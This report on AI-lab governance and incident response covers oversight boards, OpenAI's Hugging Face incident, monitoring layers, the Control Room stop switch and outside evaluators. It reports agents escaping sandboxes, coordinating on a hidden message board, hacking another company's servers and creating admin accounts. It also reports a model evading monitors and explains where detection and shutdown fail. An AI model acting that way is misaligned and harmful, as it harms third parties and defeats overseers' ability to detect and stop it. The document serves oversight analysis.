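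Altman left the SSC in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run US Cyber Command and knows how states break into networks; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Kolter was the only member who worked in machine learning research, so the committee relied heavily on him to judge whether a model had been tested well.

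Management agreed to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It would also receive reports on how models behaved after release and meet regularly with the safety and security teams, who could tell it about a problem that an executive had left out of a briefing.

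### The attorneys general's conditions

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the restructuring because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

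Both attorneys general made the committee central to their terms. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the SSC in the nonprofit, outside the for-profit company. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release. So it could, for example, stop a model that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow because the framework has no threshold for the danger involved.

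The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This appears to go further than the framework, which lets OpenAI launch without waiting for the committee. The memorandum requires the approval right to match the practice before the restructuring, so the committee may already have been approving major launches. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it.

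Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups, checked how well OpenAI was keeping its promises. The groups regard OpenAI's restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they credited the company where they found that it had complied.

| Condition | Position in early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain |
| --- | --- |
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Still in force |
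| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | In the company's charter, but the Hugging Face attack raises doubts about practice |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can attend all the company's board meetings | Kolter remains chair |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Nobody named, with the deadline in late October |
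| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | No public sign of staff who work on oversight |

The scope of the second condition depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase. In an earlier assessment, Not For Private Gain noted that the attorneys general's definition includes all actions and decisions of the SSC's members. On that reading, the committee could take up a disputed launch, and the company's directors would then have to disregard the cost of delaying it.

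The overlap between the two boards makes it harder for the nonprofit to act as a separate check on the company. By September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Altman and the company's other directors therefore held most of the seats on the board that can reverse his decisions. Two directors who joined both boards in July lead businesses that are significant OpenAI customers, which gives them a reason to want the next model soon. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, which seems a modest remedy.

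A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) at the time of the restructuring that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The nonprofit could also give up its control. Its power over the company's board comes from a special class of shares, and under the California memorandum its own directors decide whether to relinquish them. They must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a material reduction in those shares' rights, which gives the state some time to react but no veto. OpenAI's reported plans for a public listing make the nonprofit's hold on its control a more pressing question, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a listing.

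### What the committee has stopped

For the SSC's first two years, outsiders could not tell whether it had ever used its power. Just after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* Not For Private Gain quotes his May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's questions before its "final review" had also held up a model on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

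This is good evidence against Weissman's claim, at least for the period since 2024. The words "final review" also suggest that some launches wait for the committee. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and so can't tell whether the delays produced better safeguards. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked for little.

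The committee's part in the largest known case, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, is unclear. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She also described a trade-off, since a model that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models. Her explanation suggests that management made the decision, although the committee may have been consulted or may have pressed for it.

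The Hugging Face attack in July happened while OpenAI's models were still being tested, so there was no release for the committee to halt. But the committee's mandate also covers development, which gave it the authority to ask how OpenAI was containing the models. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures of OpenAI's sandboxes. If its members first heard of them after the attack, they could not have used their authority to prevent it. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

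Part-time directors are unlikely to find such problems on their own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a full account of the nonprofit's duties. Still, the SSC would be more effective with a few analysts of its own. Under the memorandum, if the nonprofit and the company disagree about what support the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board has the final say. Analysts on loan from the company would be better than none, but they would have to return to the managers whose work they had criticised.

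### Anthropic's board and trust

The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) comes mainly from a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly. The trustees would have to find directors willing to do it and replace those who refused. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is meant to have five members with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

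Electing directors is a slow way to influence a launch. On 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the trust more direct powers. The trustees can require Anthropic to arrange an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and they approve the reviewers, though the review may be private. Anthropic must also brief them regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, including its plans.

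The current policy gives the trust another way to trigger a review. Outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is compulsory once the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research. The trust can find that a report is too heavily redacted without the agreement of Amodei, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board. This power is useful because the company decides what to redact.

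These powers give the trustees better information, but mostly too late to stop a decision. The trustees normally receive a Risk Report only after Amodei and Kaplan have approved it. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of that approval and have 30 days to comment, so the trustees could read a serious criticism more than a month after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the trust and the board see the report, and may later require this. The regular briefings can warn the trustees earlier, but a decision has to wait for their approval only in the marginal-risk case.

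Every quarter, the board receives an update on staff reports of possible violations of the policy, including unfounded ones. Anthropic must also tell the board promptly about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither comes from AI research, although Narasimhan has experience with products that must be proven safe before sale.

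There is no public case of Anthropic's board or trust delaying or changing a release, and the sceptics' complaint starts with that. At one point the trust had appointed only one director, though it was entitled to choose three of the five, and it was down to three trustees, none with technical expertise in AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, thezvi still thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

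The law also requires the directors the trust elects to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The trust therefore can't expect a director to ignore lost profit when deciding whether to hold back a profitable model. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, are not allowed to consider lost profit when they decide on safety and security.

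The sceptics can overstate this. A public benefit corporation's directors may put safety ahead of profit, and if they reach that decision through a reasonable process, they would have a good chance of defending it in court. The trustees have no shares that would lose value if they objected. The trust's power over the board may also influence Amodei without being used, because he knows that the trustees can replace the directors he answers to. Outsiders cannot confirm or rule out this influence, because it leaves no public trace.

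### What Anthropic's listing changes

The trust kept its majority of board seats when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under a new arrangement introduced with the sale, a company called Founder LLC holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

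Anthropic's structure protects it from investors who might want to elect a board that would speed up launches. Its prospectus warned buyers that this structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, and that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose. Public shareholders who bought after that warning have less reason to complain about a pause.

However, the founders who gained this power include Amodei and Kaplan, the two people who approve Risk Reports. Amodei has only one vote of seven, so his colleagues could outvote him, but the group is close-knit and has worked together since before the company existed. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's position depends on the consent of people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

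Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and doesn't require its nominating and governance committee to be independent. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to give a seat on the committee to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, so the trustees' knowledge of AI will matter more.

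### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have no known equivalent of the SSC or the LTBT. Google DeepMind's framework refers decisions to governance bodies made up of Google employees. The directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, could overrule these bodies, but the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes that elect those directors.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chair and chief executive, holds a majority of its votes. Shareholders have struggled to persuade him on other safety questions. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, so a director who wanted to stop one of xAI's models would have to persuade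 him.

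## Incident response and the authority to stop a model

A committee of directors can delay a launch for a week, but if a model is breaking into another company's servers outside working hours, someone much more junior has to decide whether to turn it off. This arrangement failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company has since published a good deal about how quickly it can now detect and stop a misbehaving model, but less about who has the authority to stop one.

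### Two plans for one kind of emergency

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework summarises the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan in about a page and has one sentence on its Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan.

Under the safety plan, the company may learn of an incident from an automated alarm, an employee's concern, a customer complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then triage the report by deciding whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. A response team contains the damage and works out the root cause and how far the incident reached. Afterwards, the company fixes the underlying problem, holds a retrospective "if needed" and checks whether it has to notify any authorities.

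The summary omits the severity levels, who gets called at night, and who may stop and restart a run. The full plan may cover all of this, but OpenAI promised clearer rules on most of these points after the July incident, so the plan probably didn't cover them well.

It is also unclear which plan applies when the intruder is a model. A security team normally removes an intruder's access, fixes the vulnerability, replaces stolen passwords and restores the service. A safety team that found a model misbehaving would want to stop using it until they understood why. If staff follow only the security routine, they will repair the server and resume using the model without knowing why it misbehaved.

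OpenAI did roughly this in early July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

### The warnings before the attack

The incident arose from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model, and the research model did most of the damage. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident came from those 198.

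While looking for answers, the agents escaped their sandboxes, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently. They found that more than 1,000 agents had communicated on the board and more than 700 had taken part in the attack, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*.

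The message board dated from May, and staff came across signs of trouble several times before OpenAI stopped the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, is the source for the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training runs continued |
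| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
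| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to defend, because the responders already had most of the facts they needed. They had linked the scanning to the test and knew the agents were using the board to move around the network.

The agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network, which was not their assigned target, although an alert about hacking could easily look like an expected result of the test because ExploitGym is supposed to make models hack.

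OpenAI hasn't made the on-call staff's reasons public. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the staff thought the activity was harmless, worried about the cost of stopping the run, or doubted that they had the authority to stop it, and each of these would need a different remedy.

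On 5 July, the leaders in charge of OpenAI's response did not understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. Responders had described the board eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May, but that information had not reached the leaders. They treated the matter as a break-in, blocking the route the agents had used and reporting the flaw to the company that makes the software. The rebuild wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July and had a new board later that day.

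OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its blog post than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the post it uses "should have". The second wording is fairer, because the missing step in June was the decision to act.

Several outside readers also focused on the delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* called the timeline the interesting part of the report. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security analysis firm IANS, found significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

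### Who stopped the test

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents gained control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

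The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also fallen on weekends. Agents keep working at weekends, when on-call staff are most likely to make the first decision without senior colleagues.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI discovered its models' role after its investigators came across some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

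In its account of the incident, OpenAI attributes the containment to "responders" and to teams that reported regularly to executive leadership, but does not name anyone who ordered it. On 20 July the responders blocked all runs of ExploitGym, cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks and finished removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

Finding every running copy of the research model took longer. By 23 July staff had locked down the weights and reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down a saved version from the same family that staff had missed. By then everyone involved agreed that the models should be off, and OpenAI presumably had the authority to stop them, but it lacked a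 reliable way to find and stop every job that used them.

### What the monitors missed and what they catch now

Before July, OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's step-by-step reasoning. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place. The alerts came from a tool that monitored networks and accounts, which could show that something unusual was happening on a server but not what the agents were trying to do.

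The agents' reasoning was often frank enough that a fairly simple monitor could have detected the attack. One agent that declined to join in called the others' actions "clearly infrastructure hacking". Others noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised but continued anyway.

OpenAI also found afterwards that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions, which the testers had left out. The July test therefore doesn't show that customers faced the same danger, but staff who run a model without that software and those instructions need to watch it much more closely.

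The expanded system works in layers. According to Help Net Security, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. If they detect something suspicious, other models examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use. Business Today adds that investigating agents can then read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

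To test this system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had made a similar but vaguer claim in August, that its monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

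The replay probably overstates the system's performance. OpenAI ran the replay on its own records, and had used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour. If the replayed system included those improvements, OpenAI was testing it partly on the incident used to improve it. The warning time also depends on what counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. The replay therefore seems to start from a later event, perhaps the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine and got past the network controls.

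The 20 September incident is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. A research model in training used a network fault to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the contact within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In July, more than 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

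OpenAI measured these times too, and one quick response doesn't show how often the monitors miss something. The monitors also work best on models that write down what they are doing. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors, so the figures from July and September may not hold for later models.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real emergency

Since August, OpenAI's rules have included two 30-minute limits. Under the first, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a concern. The second applies to the most serious alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, which page staff at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

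Suppose Heron escapes from its sandbox at 2.00 in the morning and the monitors raise a concern at 2.15. An engineer could get the page as late as 2.45 and still be considering it at 3.15, the deadline for ruling out a real emergency. Heron could then have been loose for an hour and a quarter even though everyone met their targets. In September the responder was far quicker. A response within an hour and a quarter would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, but a more capable model might need less time.

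The second limit is the more important change. On 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue because they did not think they were required to stop it. Under the new rule, a responder who is still unsure after half an hour should pause the run. This makes it easier for a junior engineer to interrupt an expensive experiment, because they no longer have to prove that something is wrong.

The deadline for a pause only helps if someone first classifies the alert as severe. In August OpenAI was developing a list of triggers for escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The June alert involved both, so under such a list it should have reached more senior people. It is less clear whether the 19 July alert would have, because it concerned unusual account activity and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. If they had treated it as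 severe from the start, the deadline would have been about 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

The rule also works badly if false alarms are common, because responders will either stop many legitimate runs or get used to declaring alerts false. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed correct warnings in 2026 even without a deadline. A deadline could make this worse, because a tired engineer who calls an alert a false positive can let the run continue and go back to bed. OpenAI could guard against this by having a second person check a sample of those decisions the next day.

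OpenAI's wording leaves the responders some discretion. They "have the option" to end an experiment and are "expected" to pause one. In August, the company was building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page, and it hoped to eventually make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

The published rule doesn't cover what happens if a research lead disagrees with the responder. The lead may know more about the model and may be right that the alert is harmless, but also has the most to lose from a pause. OpenAI promised in August to specify who can stop a run. That rule would protect an engineer who pauses a run at night only if it barred the research lead from overruling the pause until someone independent had reviewed it.

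### The central stop switch

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room that can stop any research job that uses a model. It addresses a problem from late July, when staff were still finding copies of the research model that needed to be shut down.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how a job is stopped. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the engine rejects the request, and the model produces no more output for that job.

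OpenAI put the shutdown switch in the inference engine because researchers constantly write and change their own job code. A shutdown function in that code would work only if every researcher included it and nobody broke it, and a model that could alter the code might disable it. There are fewer inference engines than job scripts, and they are more uniform, so there is less to protect.

The model's output stops at most 35 seconds after the order, because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of requiring a new one for every request. OpenAI wants to cut this delay to zero, which would be welcome but would save little time overall, since detection took up to 15 minutes in September and a responder may take another 30 minutes to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction reaches Control Room.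 It also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the switch, or how many interventions followed false alerts.

The model that monitors each frontier training run can trigger Control Room to stop the run without a person's order, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (in Russian). This is probably the right choice for a fast-moving attack, because stopping late may allow harm to people outside the company, while stopping by mistake wastes computing and some of the researchers' time.

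If Control Room itself fails, OpenAI blocks all requests until the service returns, so an attacker who knocked it out would stop the models instead of letting them run without it. This rule already covered research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. Without those checks, a forgotten copy like the one from July could go unnoticed again.

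Cutting off a model's output doesn't undo what it has already done, so the security team still has to finish containing the incident. According to CIOL, the research job may keep running after Control Room withdraws permission, though it gets no more output from the model. Programs that the model has started on somebody else's server could also keep running. In July, responders had to remove the agents' accounts and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

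Control Room covers research. OpenAI's public services run on more centralised infrastructure and have their own systems for taking a model down.

### Permission to restart

Restarting calls for more caution than stopping, because by then the company knows that something went wrong and has time to think. In early July, OpenAI was less cautious about restarting than stopping. Cyber tests resumed two days after responders opened a security incident, before the company understood how the agents had been communicating. The responders had fixed the flaw they knew about, and that seems to have been enough for the tests to resume.

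OpenAI took much longer to resume work on its most capable models after 20 September. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家, which cites the company's own account. The Insider counted it as OpenAI's second pause in three months; the first followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

The September model did far less harm than the July agents, yet OpenAI halted much more than the run that had gone wrong. After July, it could no longer assume that fixing one flaw was enough. It also faced outside pressure to be cautious, so the 11-day halt is not a reliable guide to what it would do in a quieter year.

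OpenAI now decides case by case whether work with the models involved in the July attack may resume, depending on the environment, the network and the monitoring. In August, the company said its safety incident plan would specify who decides on each step, including pausing work, isolating systems, telling affected parties and approving a restart. The descriptions published since then do not name an officer for any of these decisions.

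Control Room adds a technical barrier by requiring any research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. If the system enforces this strictly, nobody can restart such a job without a recorded approval. OpenAI and Microsoft could not ensure this when their joint board was supposed to approve uses of GPT-4. However, if the research team can approve its own safety case, the barrier will mainly stop people who forget to complete the paperwork.

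A better arrangement would let many people stop a run but require someone outside the project to approve the restart. That person should see evidence from both the security and safety teams. In early July, a restart that looked reasonable to the people repairing a server would have looked reckless to anyone who knew about the message board.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the investigation and the remedies. They are better suited to judging a long pause than to responding to urgent alerts at night. Having the advisory group review every restart after a severe incident would suit its role and take little of its time, since such incidents should be rare.

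### Telling the people affected

Once OpenAI had connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face, it quickly told the company, on 20 July, and the public, on 21 July. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report, which followed five weeks later. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack.

OpenAI was slower in a case involving access to a portal for Medicare, a government health insurance program. The access took place in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September.

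Some delay after discovery is reasonable, since a company needs to establish what happened before it alarms anyone. But the owner of a system can act on incomplete information, for example by changing passwords or preserving its logs, and it loses that chance if the warning comes late. The speed in July may also be partly due to Hugging Face, which had already published news of its break-in and was helping OpenAI identify the attacker. The government depended much more on OpenAI to warn it about the portal.

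OpenAI's summary of its safety plan mentions legal reporting duties and other outreach that may be "advisable". Its planned rules on decision rights would cover notifying affected parties "where appropriate". A company that has found its own model in someone else's system is not the best judge of what is appropriate, because telling the system's owner may bring bad publicity and a lawsuit. A fixed internal deadline for a first warning, even if the warning had few details, would remove some of the temptation to delay.

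Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told the Daily Caller News Foundation in an article carried by The Western Journal that OpenAI's own report was a better argument against self-monitoring than any his group could make. He credited OpenAI with improving its security but wanted enforceable rules. His criticism applies especially to disclosure, because outsiders can't ask about an incident they have never heard of.

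### Raising the alarm from inside

OpenAI employees who saw the message board in late May were the first to notice the problem. The company's safety plan lists employee escalation as one way it detects incidents, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not know what these employees had seen. Whether the team never reported it or the report never reached those leaders, OpenAI lost almost six weeks in which it could have investigated the message board.

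Whoever saw the model behaving oddly in May may not have known whether it was a safety problem, a security problem or a harmless quirk of training. Companies often think of internal reporting as protection for whistleblowers who accuse management of wrongdoing, but this person was probably not making such an accusation. For cases like this, staff need one place to send an observation, without first having to decide which plan it falls under, and somebody there to compare it with other reports. OpenAI's August reforms partly meet this need, since they are meant to route automated alerts and employees' observations through the same process.

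Anthropic has a channel for reporting suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is useful to an employee who thinks the company has broken a promise, but less suited to an engineer who has noticed strange behaviour in a test and doesn't suspect a violation.

Anthropic leaves decisions on development and deployment to the two executives who approve its Risk Reports, and Google DeepMind refers these decisions to internal governance bodies. Both arrangements suit decisions that can wait for a meeting, but an engineer who gets an alert at night needs to know in advance whether they may stop the run without waiting for approval.

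## Outside reviewers and legal duties

Almost everyone with a say over a model's training and release, from the engineer on call to the directors, belongs to the company or its parent. Outsiders can influence the release of a model such as Heron by advising the company, which is free to ignore them, by publishing their findings so that customers, journalists and governments can act on them, or by blocking the release.

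During 2026, developers gave outsiders more access and more freedom to publish, but still decided for themselves whether to release a model. Among the arrangements below, only EU law gives an outside authority a standing power to take a model off the market.

| Arrangement | Advice to the company | Publishing a finding | Blocking a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside tests before an OpenAI launch | Yes | With OpenAI's approval | No |
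| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Yes | Yes, with limits that vary by assessor | No |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Yes | Yes, subject to redactions | No |
| Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Yes | Often, though a review may be private | No |
| US federal testing before release | Yes | The testing framework is itself unpublished | No |
| State laws in California and New York | No | The company must publish | No, but penalties can follow |
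| EU law | Yes | The company must publish summaries | Yes, through restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### Tests before a launch

For years, developers have invited outside specialists to test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these tests as a way to confirm or add evidence for the company's claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, and to protect against blind spots.

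The testers have had little control over what the public learns. In a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies (2025), OpenAI said that it publishes agreed excerpts from testers' reports and makes the final decision on what goes into a system card. Testers could publish without permission only if they ran their tests again on the released model.

METR worked under similar terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it good access for a technical test: to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's unedited reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Readers can't tell whether those teams changed anything.

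Testers can also run out of time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. OpenAI said it then fixed a problem with the safeguards, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version. It could advise OpenAI but had no power to delay the release until it had checked the fix.

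### Anthropic lets METR in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it can't make all its safety evidence public, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Independent evaluators, starting with METR, are meant to see that evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be experts in frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

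Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

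Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level. Anthropic's other partner is Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which also has more limited access and publication rights than METR.

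METR's first big report under this arrangement, published on 5 November, was an early test of the redaction rule. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. As thezvi notes, the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge what might slow the acceleration down.

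This conflict is hard to avoid when the subject is automated research, because evidence that a company is speeding up dangerously also describes how it gets ahead of its rivals. METR handled the conflict about as well as it could, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The finding is public, but readers have to trust METR for the reasoning behind it.

The access still made a difference. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration before it investigated. Some of the evidence for acceleration came from unreleased models, and without them the rate of progress looks much steadier. Someone who tests only released products would probably have missed the acceleration.

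METR takes no payment for this work, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. Because METR's work depends on that access, it has some reason not to annoy these companies, which also choose their evaluators.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the six-person team is too small. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell says that employee-level access also brings "employee-level volume", and that six people who must also design their own tests will leave a lot unread.

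The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some support to this. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A post by thezvi sets out the terms. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who run them. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems and their tests. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

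| Assessor | Subject | Access | Time and reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and saved versions, training data, monitoring systems, behaviour that monitors flagged, and researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
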